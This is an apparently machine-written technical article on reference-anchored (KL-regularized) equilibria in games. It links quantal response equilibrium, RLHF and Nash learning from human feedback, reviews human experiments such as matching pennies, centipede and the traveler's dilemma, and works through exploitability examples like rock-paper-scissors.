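# What anchoring a policy to a reference model does to the equilibrium it reaches

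## What is a reference-anchored equilibrium?

A reference-anchored equilibrium is the outcome of a game in which each player maximises its payoff minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed policy, called the reference model. Such penalties are common in machine learning. Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually penalise it for drifting from the version they started with, and builders of game-playing programs have penalised drift from policies copied from human play. The resulting policy generally differs from the one that payoff alone would select, and more training does not remove the difference, because the training optimises payoff minus the penalty.

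### Policies, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A policy is a probability distribution over actions in each situation. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each is a policy. So is a language model, which gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A single agent aims to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy's 2025 overview, *Reinforcement Learning*). In a game, a player's reward, or payoff, also depends on what the other players do. We write u_i(π) for player i's expected payoff when all players follow the policies listed in π.

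Two small games serve as examples. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the second game, two drivers meet on a narrow road and each picks a side, left or right. Both get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 otherwise. This game is general-sum, which means that there is no restriction on how the players' payoffs relate, so the players can win or lose together.

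A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. Matching pennies has one, in which both players choose heads with 50% probability. The road game has three, in which both players always choose left, both always choose right, or both toss a fair coin.

Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy. Suppose player 1 shows heads 70% of the time. Player 2 can then show tails every round, winning 70% of rounds and losing 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 per round. If player 1 shows heads half the time instead, player 2 gains nothing on average.

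### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a policy is: H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where the sum runs over actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has entropy 0.69, a 70/30 coin 0.61, and a coin that always lands heads 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference μ:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/μ(a)]

The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference μ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference plays heads 90% of the time, a fair coin has a divergence of 0.51 nats from it. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies gives a different value, 0.37 nats. The divergence is infinite if π ever takes an action to which μ gives probability zero, so a KL penalty rules out such actions.

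When the reference μ is uniform over n actions, KL(π‖μ) equals log n − H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Penalising distance from a uniform reference is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, and researchers call this special case entropy regularization.

### The anchored payoff and its fixed point

In the anchored game, player i maximises

u_i(π) − τ KL(π_i‖μ_i)

where μ_i is that player's reference and τ, the anchor strength, sets the price of each nat of departure. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used this payoff for games with any number of players. (Notation varies a good deal here. They write λ for the strength and τ for the reference policy, and other papers write α or β for the strength.)

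To find the best policy, hold the other players' policies still and let q(a) be the expected payoff of action a against them. Player i then maximises Σ π(a)q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/μ(a)], with the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same for every action:

q(a) − τ log[π(a)/μ(a)] − τ = constant

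Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = μ(a) exp(q(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Call this policy π\*. Substituting it back shows that any other policy π earns exactly τ KL(π‖π\*) less than π\* does, so the maximum is unique.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For any two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = [μ(a)/μ(b)] × exp[(q(a) − q(b))/τ]

For any two actions, the player multiplies the reference's odds by a factor that depends on the difference in their payoffs. If one action's payoff is higher by τ, the player multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7.

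In a game, q(a) depends on the other players' policies, and those depend in turn on this one. An anchored equilibrium is a set of policies that satisfies the formula for every player at once, which is why people speak of a fixed point. Take matching pennies again, and give player 1 a reference that shows heads 90% of the time and player 2 a uniform one. Solving the two equations together gives:

| Anchor strength τ | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
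|---|---|---|
| very large | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 77.0% | 25.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 44.6% |
| approaching 0 | 50% | 50% |

The pattern at the two ends of the table holds generally. As τ grows, the payoff term matters less and each policy approaches its reference. As τ shrinks, the payoff term dominates, and if the reference gives every action some probability, any policies the equilibria approach form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the middle rows, one player's anchor also affects the other player's policy. At τ = 1, Player 2 shows heads only a quarter of the time, even though its reference and its Nash policy are both 50% heads. This is because Player 1's policy keeps some of its reference's bias toward heads, which makes tails more profitable for Player 2.

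When the reference is uniform, μ(a) cancels and the probabilities are proportional to exp(q(a)/τ). This is the logit form of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Economists developed QRE to describe human play. According to *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey showed that a path of these equilibria runs from uniform play at infinite τ to a particular limit as τ falls to zero, and that the path is unique for almost all games. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues treat the uniform and general cases together and call the reference a "magnet".

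### One player: reinforcement learning from human feedback

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recommends checking any correspondence between games and learning problems by setting the number of players to one. With one player and a uniform reference, the QRE becomes the solution of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives this policy as the resting point of a simple learning rule and notes that it is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, with reward in place of negative energy.

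With a language model as the reference, the one-player case is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model r that gives each response a score. As Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, set it out, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), so only the difference in scores matters. Training then raises the expected score while charging the policy for its KL divergence from the model it started as. No opponent appears, so q(a) is simply the score, and the formula gives the answer outright:

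π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

for each prompt. The trained model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

How much the reweighting does depends heavily on τ. Suppose the reference gives a good response probability 1% and a mediocre one 99%, and the good response scores higher by 1. At τ = 1 the optimal policy gives the good response about 2.7%. At τ = 0.1 it gives it 99.6%. A response that the reference would never produce stays at zero for every τ, whatever its score. (These are optima; actual training may stop short of them.)

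### The preference game

A single score per response cannot represent some patterns of preference, such as cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people who each rank three responses consistently. Two of the three people prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

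The alternative is a two-player game in which each player submits a response to the same prompt. A player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's response to the other's. The two payoffs always sum to one, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. At its Nash equilibrium, both players can use the same policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-response cycle, that policy gives each response a probability of one third.

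Munos and colleagues then add the anchor. Player 1's payoff for policy π against π′ becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The last term credits player 1 with the opponent's penalty. It keeps the sum of payoffs constant and has no effect on player 1's choice, since player 1 does not control π′. The equilibrium therefore satisfies the fixed-point formula already derived, with q(y) equal to the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the equilibrium policy itself. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write it in logarithms: the equilibrium's logits, meaning its log-probabilities up to a constant, equal the reference's logits plus expected preference divided by the anchor strength. They list Nash-MD, the algorithm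 of Munos and colleagues, and several successors as methods that all aim at this one point.

In the three-response cycle, suppose the reference gives the first response a probability of 80% and the others 10% each. With τ = 0.1, the fixed point is about 63%, 7% and 30%. The third response gains because people tend to prefer it to the first, and the second loses because people tend to prefer the first to it. The first keeps nearly two thirds of the probability, although the preferences are symmetric across the three responses.

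The same framework covers conversations with several turns. Lang and colleagues compare whole conversations and compute the KL divergence over them, and show that this divergence equals the sum of the expected divergences at each turn.

### How many equilibria there are

At least one anchored equilibrium always exists, because each player's best policy varies continuously with the other players' policies. Whether there is only one depends on the kind of game.

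For two players a short argument settles the zero-sum case. Suppose a game had two anchored equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), where x and x′ are player 1's policies and y and y′ are player 2's. Let A and B be the two players' payoff matrices. Take logarithms of the fixed-point formula for x and for x′, subtract one from the other, multiply by x − x′ and sum over actions. The reference cancels, and so does Z. Doing the same for player 2 and adding the results leaves

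τ [KL(x‖x′) + KL(x′‖x) + KL(y‖y′) + KL(y′‖y)] = (x − x′)ᵀ(A + B)(y − y′)

In a zero-sum game, A + B is zero, so the right side is zero. The four divergences cannot be negative, so each must be zero and the two equilibria are the same. The same holds for constant-sum games. The argument works for any τ above zero and any reference. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness for the anchored preference game in essentially this way, and Lang and colleagues extend the result to conversations. At τ = 0, the left side is zero whatever the divergences are, so the argument fails. For instance, in a game where every payoff is zero, every pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, but the only anchored equilibrium is the pair of references.

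In a general-sum game the right side need not vanish. It can be positive, and a small enough τ then lets two different equilibria balance the equation. The road game shows where this happens. With uniform references, let m be the probability of left minus the probability of right. Both drivers' m must satisfy

m = tanh(m/2τ)

For τ of 0.5 or more, the only solution is m = 0, where both drivers choose left half the time. Below 0.5, two more solutions appear. At τ = 0.25, the drivers may both choose left 98% of the time, both choose right 98% of the time, or both choose each side half the time. Kianercy and Galstyan mapped how the rest points of all two-player, two-action games depend on τ, which they call temperature, under entropy regularization. Games like matching pennies have a single rest point at every temperature, while coordination games can have three below a critical temperature.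 Some games with just one Nash equilibrium also gain extra rest points over a middle range of temperatures, but only when the two players' temperatures differ.

Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, gives a condition that covers larger games, including all two-player games. It uses the matrix that turns the players' policies into the payoffs of their actions, leaving out any part that raises the payoffs of all of a player's actions equally. If the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a change in policies is below 2τ, there is exactly one equilibrium. In the road game the factor is 1, which gives the exact threshold of τ = 0.5. A fixed reference only adds a constant to each action's payoff in Wang's equations, so the same condition applies to any reference that gives every action some probability. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since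 matching pennies fails it at small τ and still has one equilibrium. Wang also notes that a very large τ secures stability but makes the policy too random to follow rewards closely.

### Where anchors are used, and two readings of their bias

Besides language models, anchors appear mostly in game-playing systems. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, was trained with a KL penalty for deviating from a policy learned from human games. Jacob and colleagues report that the penalty was meant to help exploration and preserve strategic variety. They anchored search to imitations of human players in chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why anchoring matters more in Diplomacy than in chess. In a two-player zero-sum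 game, a program that learns by playing itself can reach a policy that is safe against any opponent. Diplomacy also involves cooperation, which depends on conventions, and a program trained only against itself may settle on conventions that no human uses.

All these systems are biased towards the reference, which can be seen as protecting the policy from errors in the reward or as preserving the reference's faults. Training usually optimises a proxy reward, a learned or programmed stand-in for what the designers want, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting the proxy's errors without getting any better. Munos and colleagues justify their anchor partly on the grounds that the preference model may be more accurate on responses like the reference's, and that the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. However, the anchor also penalises the policy for correcting the reference's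 weaknesses. The imitation policies of Jacob and colleagues, for example, predicted human moves well but played considerably worse than the strong humans they imitated.

The odds formula lets us quantify both readings. If the proxy overrates an action by ε, the anchored policy's odds on that action are too high by a factor of exp(ε/τ), holding the other players fixed. For ε = 0.5, that factor is about 148 at τ = 0.1 and only 1.6 at τ = 1. But if the reference understates the better action's odds by a factor of k, that action needs a payoff advantage of τ log k to offset the error. A hundredfold error requires an advantage of 0.46 at τ = 0.1 and 4.6 at τ = 1. In a preference game no advantage can exceed 1, so at τ = 1 even a unanimous preference could not offset an error that large.

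## What do quantal response theory and experiments on people show?

The logit formula with a uniform reference entered game theory as a description of people who make mistakes. When people judge which of two lights is brighter, they are almost always right if the difference is large, and do little better than chance if it is tiny. Mathematical psychologists modelled such judgements as random choices whose probabilities depend on the strength of the stimulus. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied this idea to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replacing brightness with expected payoffs.

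In a game, the expected payoff of each player's actions depends on how often the other players err, so a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) has to be a fixed point. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from various earlier experiments.

### Two routes to the logit form

The original derivation assumes that players perceive payoffs with error. A player perceives the payoff of action a as q(a) + τε(a), where q(a) is the true expected payoff, and picks the action with the highest perceived payoff. The errors ε(a) are independent draws from one distribution, and τ sets their size. The logit form results when this is the extreme-value distribution, in which an error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

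Let x be the error on action a. For a to look best, the error on every other action b must fall below x + [q(a) − q(b)]/τ. Multiplying those probabilities together and averaging over x gives

∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ_b exp([q(b) − q(a)]/τ)

and 1/S is just exp(q(a)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve, known as probit. (Economists usually report the precision λ, which is 1/τ.)

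In the other route, the player randomises on purpose rather than by mistake. It maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its policy, and the solution is the fixed-point formula from the previous section with a uniform reference. The entropy term can stand for the effort of choosing precisely, since a player who makes no effort picks at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test* instead justifies the term by the value of exploration, because a player who always takes the action that looks best learns little about the others.

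The two routes give identical choice probabilities, so researchers cannot distinguish them from data on choices alone. For this topic, it matters more whether τ is estimated or chosen. McKelvey described QRE as a statistical model of behaviour as an outsider sees it. In that use, τ is a feature of people that researchers estimate, and the formula is a hypothesis that may be false. A developer who trains a policy with an entropy or KL penalty chooses τ and writes the penalty into the objective. The formula then holds at the optimum by construction, and a trained policy that doesn't match it hasn't reached the optimum. Experiments on people therefore cannot confirm or refute the mathematics of anchored training, but they can show whether the formula's distinctive effects are large enough to see in real play, and where the formula fails to describe behaviour.

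### A player's own payoffs

The best-known of those effects appears in games where the Nash equilibrium is random. Take matching pennies with one payoff left open. Row chooses up or down, Column chooses left or right, and the entries give Row's payoff and then Column's, in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Down | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

Column is willing to randomise only if left and right give the same expected payoff, which happens when Row plays up exactly half the time, whatever X is. Raising X from 40 to 90 therefore leaves Row's behaviour in the Nash equilibrium unchanged, even though it makes playing up far more attractive to Row. Column instead reduces how often it plays left from 20% to 10%, which keeps Row indifferent between up and down.

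In a QRE, Row plays up more often as X rises. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) proved this for a game of the same shape in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Suppose X rose and Row did not play up more often. Column, who gains from a mismatch, would then play left at least as often as before. With X higher and left at least as common, up would have a higher payoff than before, so Row would play it more often, which contradicts the assumption. The proof requires only that players choose an action more often when its payoff rises, not that their errors follow a particular distribution.

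People behave this way in experiments. Jack Ochs ran three games with this structure in 1995, with sixteen people in each and at least 56 rounds, and found that Row players chose up more often when it could pay them more. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber later ran the game in the table. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) lists the results by session. With X at 90, Row players chose up between 61% and 68% of the time in all six sessions. There were only two sessions with X at 40, and Row players chose up 46% of the time in one and 64% in the other.

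The next table compares the solutions of the logit equations for X = 90 with the average of the six sessions. The solutions assume that players care only about average earnings.

| | Row plays up | Column plays left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |
| Logit QRE, τ = 1 cent | 61% | 10% |
| τ = 2 cents | 70% | 12% |
| τ = 5 cents | 86% | 19% |
| τ = 10 cents | 89% | 31% |
| τ = 20 cents | 83% | 42% |
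| τ very large | 50% | 50% |
| Observed | 64% | 23% |

As τ grows and play moves from Nash to uniform, Row's probability of playing up rises from 50% to close to 90%, then falls back to 50%. It rises because Column's noise makes left more common than at Nash, and Row takes advantage. No value of τ fits both players' observed play. When τ is set to match Row's observed 64%, Column's predicted figure is either 11% or 49%, but the observed figure is 23%. When τ is set to match Column's figure, Row's is far too high. Goeree and colleagues found the same in Ochs's data, where the logit model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overestimates its size.

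Goeree and colleagues address this by adding risk aversion. They let the value of x cents be x^(1−r), and estimated r at 0.43 for the experiments of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. A payoff nine times as large is then worth only about three and a half times as much. With this risk aversion but no noise, the Nash equilibrium has Column playing left 22% of the time, almost exactly as observed, but Row's predicted frequency is still 50%. Changing Row's prediction requires noise, and the model with both noise and risk aversion gave predictions close to the data.

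An extra parameter usually improves a fit, so it matters that they also tested the idea on a game built for the purpose. Each player chooses between a safe action, which pays 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which pays 10 or 370. They proved that in any QRE with risk-neutral players and errors that favour neither action, Column picks the risky action at least half the time. In the experiment, Column players picked it 35% of the time overall and less than half the time in each of the six sessions, which noise alone can't explain. The same people's choices between lotteries gave an r of 0.31, not far below the 0.44 estimated from the game.

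I would put less weight on r as a literal measure of risk aversion.

Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets, a procedure meant to make people act as if they were risk-neutral, yet the estimate of r from his data was still 0.42. Either the procedure does not work, as Goeree and colleagues conclude, or r partly reflects another reason people undervalue large payoffs.

Payoff size raises a further problem. Only the ratio q/τ appears in the logit formula, so multiplying a player's payoffs by four has the same effect as dividing that player's τ by four. This equivalence is exact for a policy trained with a penalty. But when McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber quadrupled Row's payoffs in one pair of games, play barely changed. Row played Up 63% of the time with the original payoffs and 59% with the larger ones, and Column played Left about a quarter of the time in both games. Risk aversion can also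 explain this, because it too changes with the stakes and can have the opposite effect.

These experiments all ran for many rounds, but in 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported a version that people played only once. Row earned 80 cents for a match and 40 for a mismatch, and Column the reverse. People split almost evenly between their two choices. When the experimenters raised Row's payoff for up and left from 80 to 320 cents, 96% of Row players chose up and 16% of Column players chose left. In the Nash equilibrium, those figures are 50% and 12.5%. Solving the logit equations with the same τ for both players gives Row at most about an 85% chance of choosing up, so QRE understates the effect here. That may be because QRE assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other, and people who play once have had no chance to form them. *Stochastic game theory* (Holt, 2026) accordingly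 uses models of introspection for games played once and equilibrium models for behaviour that has settled down.

### When small errors feed on each other

In many games, noise just pulls choices towards equal probabilities. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give two examples from experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues. One is a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always pays less than defecting. The Nash equilibrium has no cooperation, the logit QRE with τ = 2.5 has 22%, and people cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds. In the other game, two players each choose to insist or yield. If exactly one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 6. Otherwise both get nothing. Players yield 25% of the time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium and about 40% in the QRE with the same τ, and people yielded 37% of the time in the experiment.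 The same τ fits both games, which is encouraging, but Goeree and colleagues warn against expecting this in general.

The shift can be much larger when one player's errors change what is best for another. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot. Each pass doubles both shares and switches which player would get the larger one. In the four-stage version, if the first player takes immediately, they get $0.40 and the second player gets $0.10. If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60.

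In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes immediately. At the last stage, a player gets 320 cents by taking and 160 by passing, so the other player should take one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. When McKelvey and Palfrey had people play this game in 1992, only 7% took at the first stage. Of those who reached the second, third and fourth stages, 38%, 64% and 75% took.

The Nash argument breaks down when the last player's choices are noisy. Goeree and colleagues report a fit that replaces the logit with a power rule, in which the odds of taking equal the ratio of the payoff from taking to the payoff from passing, raised to the power 1.16. The last player then takes 69% of the time. For the player before, passing is worth 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640, or about 253 cents, against 160 for taking. The last player's occasional mistakes therefore make passing the better choice, and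 the same reasoning applies to earlier moves, back to the start of the game.

The fitted rates are 16%, 27%, 37% and 69%. They rise through the game as the real ones do, but the third is far too low, since 64% took the 160 cents at that stage. Passing there was worth about 220 cents on average, given how people actually played at the last stage, so a risk-neutral player with correct beliefs should take less than half the time, however noisy their choices are. Risk aversion of the size estimated above would make the two options nearly equal in value, which would raise the predicted rate, but not to 64%.

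The traveler's dilemma is more extreme. In the experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues (1999), two players each claimed an amount between 80 and 200 cents. Both received the lower claim. The lower claimant also got a bonus of R cents, and the higher claimant paid a penalty of R. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium for any R above one cent is for both to claim 80.

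If the other player's claim is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, raising your own claim from c by a cent has a probability of (200 − c)/120 of earning you a cent because the other claim is higher. It has a probability of 1/120 of costing you about 2R because it takes you past the other claim. Raising your claim therefore increases your expected payoff until c reaches 200 − 2R, which is 190 cents when R is 5 and 100 when R is 50. When R is 80, raising your claim never increases your expected payoff, so the best claim is 80.

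This is only a first response to a random opponent, but the same pattern holds in equilibrium. As long as noise spreads the claims out, a player can't undercut precisely enough for the bonus to make up for the lower claim. Goeree and colleagues note that for some parameter values the logit equilibrium puts almost all of its probability at the top of the range, as far from the Nash equilibrium as a claim can be. In the experiment, claims settled near the top when R was small and near the bottom when it was large, although the Nash prediction is the same for all these values of R. A small τ therefore doesn't guarantee a small shift, because the size of the shift also depends on how strongly each player's best choice reacts to the other's noise.

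### Can QRE fail a test?

By the early 2000s QRE had fitted so many experiments that some economists wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, concluded that a good fit may be no evidence for QRE. If researchers are free to choose the distribution of the errors, they can find a QRE that matches any pattern of choices in any game, provided every action has some probability.

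In a one-person example from Goeree and colleagues, one action has a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 2. The better action has no error. The worse one has an error of +2 with probability p, and otherwise a negative error that brings its average error to zero. The worse action then looks better with probability p, which can be as close to 1 as you like. The errors are unbiased and independent, but their distributions differ between the two actions. Haile and colleagues proved that the result also holds if the errors share a distribution but are not independent.

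Nearly all applied work assumes errors that are both independent and identically distributed, and this does rule things out. Goeree and colleagues went further and dropped the errors altogether. They defined a regular QRE by four conditions on how choice probabilities respond to payoffs:

- every action has some probability
- the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs
- raising an action's payoff, with the others fixed, makes it more likely
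- within a game, actions with higher payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones

In the version of matching pennies where the high payoff is 9, only a sixth of all possible outcomes satisfy these conditions. The observed own-payoff effect is in the direction they allow.

This answers the claim that QRE can fit anything, but not the more practical complaint that most studies, as Haile and colleagues point out, estimate a new τ for each treatment. Each fit then has a free parameter, so a good fit is little evidence that the model could have predicted behaviour in advance. Results are mixed when researchers hold the error distribution fixed across games. A fixed distribution worked for the traveler's dilemma, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected it in a study of auctions, and Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that it predicted poorly across the games they examined.

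Haile and colleagues propose stricter tests that compare games with the same actions but different payoffs. One test ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoff rose between two games, measured against the average change. If the error distribution is the same in both games, the probability of the top-ranked action must not fall, nor must the combined probability of the top two, the top three, and so on. A policy anchored to a non-uniform reference also passes this test, as long as the reference and τ stay fixed, because the reference cancels in the comparison.

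Most tests measure only choices and assume that beliefs are correct. Friedman (2019) also asked people playing matching-pennies games to state their beliefs about their opponent. Both choices and beliefs were noisy, which supports the basic idea, but they also systematically violated the model's conditions. Friedman attributes the violations to people not valuing money in proportion to its amount, and to a player's assigned role affecting how strategically that player thinks.

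Other theories can also explain these departures from Nash. In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared five equilibrium concepts on twelve two-action games, which people played for 200 rounds. They found that QRE did better than Nash but worse than the other three. In two of those, players respond to small samples of past experience. In the third, impulse balance equilibrium, players feel pulled towards whichever action would have paid more last time, and losses count double. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree re-analysed the data in 2011 and corrected some errors. Nash still fitted worst, but the other four concepts now performed about equally well. In other experiments, they found that impulse balance did better because of its extra weight on losses, and that it lost this advantage when they gave the other concepts the same weighting. The evidence that people depart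 from Nash is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the logit model explains why.

### From a uniform reference to a default distribution

A uniform reference means that a player who ignores payoffs picks every action equally often. This is a strange assumption for people, who have habits, and Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull dropped it in a 2002 paper on what economists call control costs. In their model, a player who makes no effort follows a default distribution over actions. Moving away from the default takes effort, which under their assumptions is proportional to the KL divergence from it. The player weighs this effort against the payoff, which gives the anchored objective with the default as μ. The errors-in-perception account can be extended to this case by adding τ log μ(a) to the perceived payoff of each action, which gives the same probabilities. The default then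 amounts to a standing bias in how attractive each action looks.

A non-uniform default preserves the first three of the four conditions for a regular QRE, as long as it gives every action some probability. It violates the fourth, because a player may choose a worse action more often than a better one out of habit. The own-payoff effect still holds, because its proof relies only on the third condition.

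The direction of the shift from Nash is harder to guess. In the earlier matching-pennies game with X = 90, suppose Row's default is 20% up and Column's is uniform. At τ = 5 cents, Row plays up 79% of the time, well above the Nash level of 50%, even though Row's anchor favours down. This happens because Column's uniform default keeps left at 24%, far above the Nash level of 10%, which makes up profitable enough to outweigh Row's default. Row's anchor does pull towards down, since Row would have played up 86% of the time with a uniform default, but Column's anchor has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

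The objection of Haile and colleagues applies again if the default can be chosen freely. For any τ and any policies that give every action some probability, setting each player's μ(a) proportional to π(a) exp(−q(a)/τ) makes those policies an anchored equilibrium. If a researcher estimates people's defaults from the same choices the model is meant to explain, those choices can therefore never contradict the model. The researcher would need to measure the defaults separately, for instance by watching what people choose when every action has the same payoff. This problem doesn't arise with a trained policy, because the developers chose the reference and can read its probabilities directly.

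## How far from exact Nash does the anchor move the equilibrium?

Exploitability is a natural measure of distance from a Nash equilibrium, because it is zero there. In a preference game, it is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against a policy exceeds 50%. For a language model, an opponent is another way of answering the prompt, so an exploitability of 0.1 means people would prefer some other response to the model's own 60% of the time.

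### The gain from switching to another response

Let π be the anchored equilibrium for one prompt, and let P(y ≻ π) be the probability that people prefer response y to a response drawn from π. In logarithms, the fixed-point formula is

P(y ≻ π) = τ log[π(y)/μ(y)] + τ log Z

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes the probability that π beats itself, which is 1/2. The right side becomes τ KL(π‖μ) + τ log Z. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original one removes Z:

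P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 = τ {log[π(y)/μ(y)] − KL(π‖μ)}

The left side is the gain from deviating to y. The equation is exact and holds for every response with nonzero probability under the reference. KL(π‖μ) is the average of log[π(y)/μ(y)] under π, so a response beats the policy exactly when its log-probability under π exceeds its log-probability under μ by more than that average.

The best reply to the policy is the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor. The anchor penalizes each further increase in a response's probability more heavily, so training stops while another increase would still raise the policy's payoff before the penalty.

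A fixed anchor therefore almost never leaves the policy at an exact Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is zero only if no response's log ratio is above the average, so all the ratios must be equal and π must be the reference itself. The anchored equilibrium is thus a Nash equilibrium only if the reference already was one. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes the exploitability of a method with a fixed reference as bounded away from zero, however long it trains.

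The same algebra works for each player in any anchored game if we replace P(y ≻ π) with the player's expected payoffs and 1/2 with the player's average payoff.

Some papers measure exploitability in the anchored payoffs instead. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines a policy's suboptimality as the most an opponent can gain when the penalty applies to both sides. An anchored equilibrium scores zero on that measure for every τ. A score near zero therefore shows that training has converged, but the policy may still be easy to beat in the original game.

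### A worked example: rock, paper, scissors

Take three responses where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and count a tie as half a win. The Nash equilibrium gives each a third. Let the reference give A 80% and the others 10% each. If the policy's probabilities are a, b and c, the gains from deviating are

- to A: (b − c)/2
- to B: (c − a)/2
- to C: (a − b)/2

Setting these equal to the right side of the identity and solving numerically gives:

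| Anchor strength τ | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 78.2% | 7.4% | 14.4% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 6.2% | 20.6% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 51.9% | 9.6% | 38.5% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 18.9% | 42.4% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 33.4% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.01 |
| approaching 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

At τ = 0.5, A comes up 73% of the time and C comes up 21% of the time. An opponent who always submits C beats A and ties with C, and so wins 83% overall, a gain of 0.33. The identity gives the same gain. The log ratio for C is log(0.206/0.1) = 0.72, the KL divergence is 0.05, and half the difference is 0.33.

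As the anchor weakens, C's share rises from 10% to 42%, overshooting its Nash level of one third, and then falls back to that level. At τ = 0.1, C is the most common response and is nine points above its Nash level, while A, the most likely response under the reference model, is only five points above its own.

The reason is clearest when τ is small and the policy is close to a third each. The reference's odds favour A over each of the others by 8 to 1. For the policy to play A no more often than the rest, A has to pay less than they do by τ log 8, or 2.08τ. Near equal probabilities the three gains average to about zero, so the gain from A must be −1.39τ and the gains from B and C must be 0.69τ each. The expressions for the gains then require

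a − b = 1.39τ and c − a = 1.39τ

and since the probabilities sum to one,

a = 1/3, b = 1/3 − 1.39τ, c = 1/3 + 1.39τ

up to terms in τ². To first order, then, the anchor moves probability from B to C and leaves A where it was. The only way to make A pay less is to have more of the response that beats it and less of the response it beats. The own-payoff experiments had the same logic at Nash, where a change in Row's payoff moved Column's behaviour and left Row's alone.

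At τ = 0.01, the approximation matches the table to a tenth of a percentage point. At τ = 0.1, it is rough, giving 33%, 19% and 47%.

So an anchor that favours a response can raise the probability of that response's counter more than the probability of the response. At τ = 0.1, the response that the trained policy most over-represents relative to the Nash equilibrium is not the reference's favourite.

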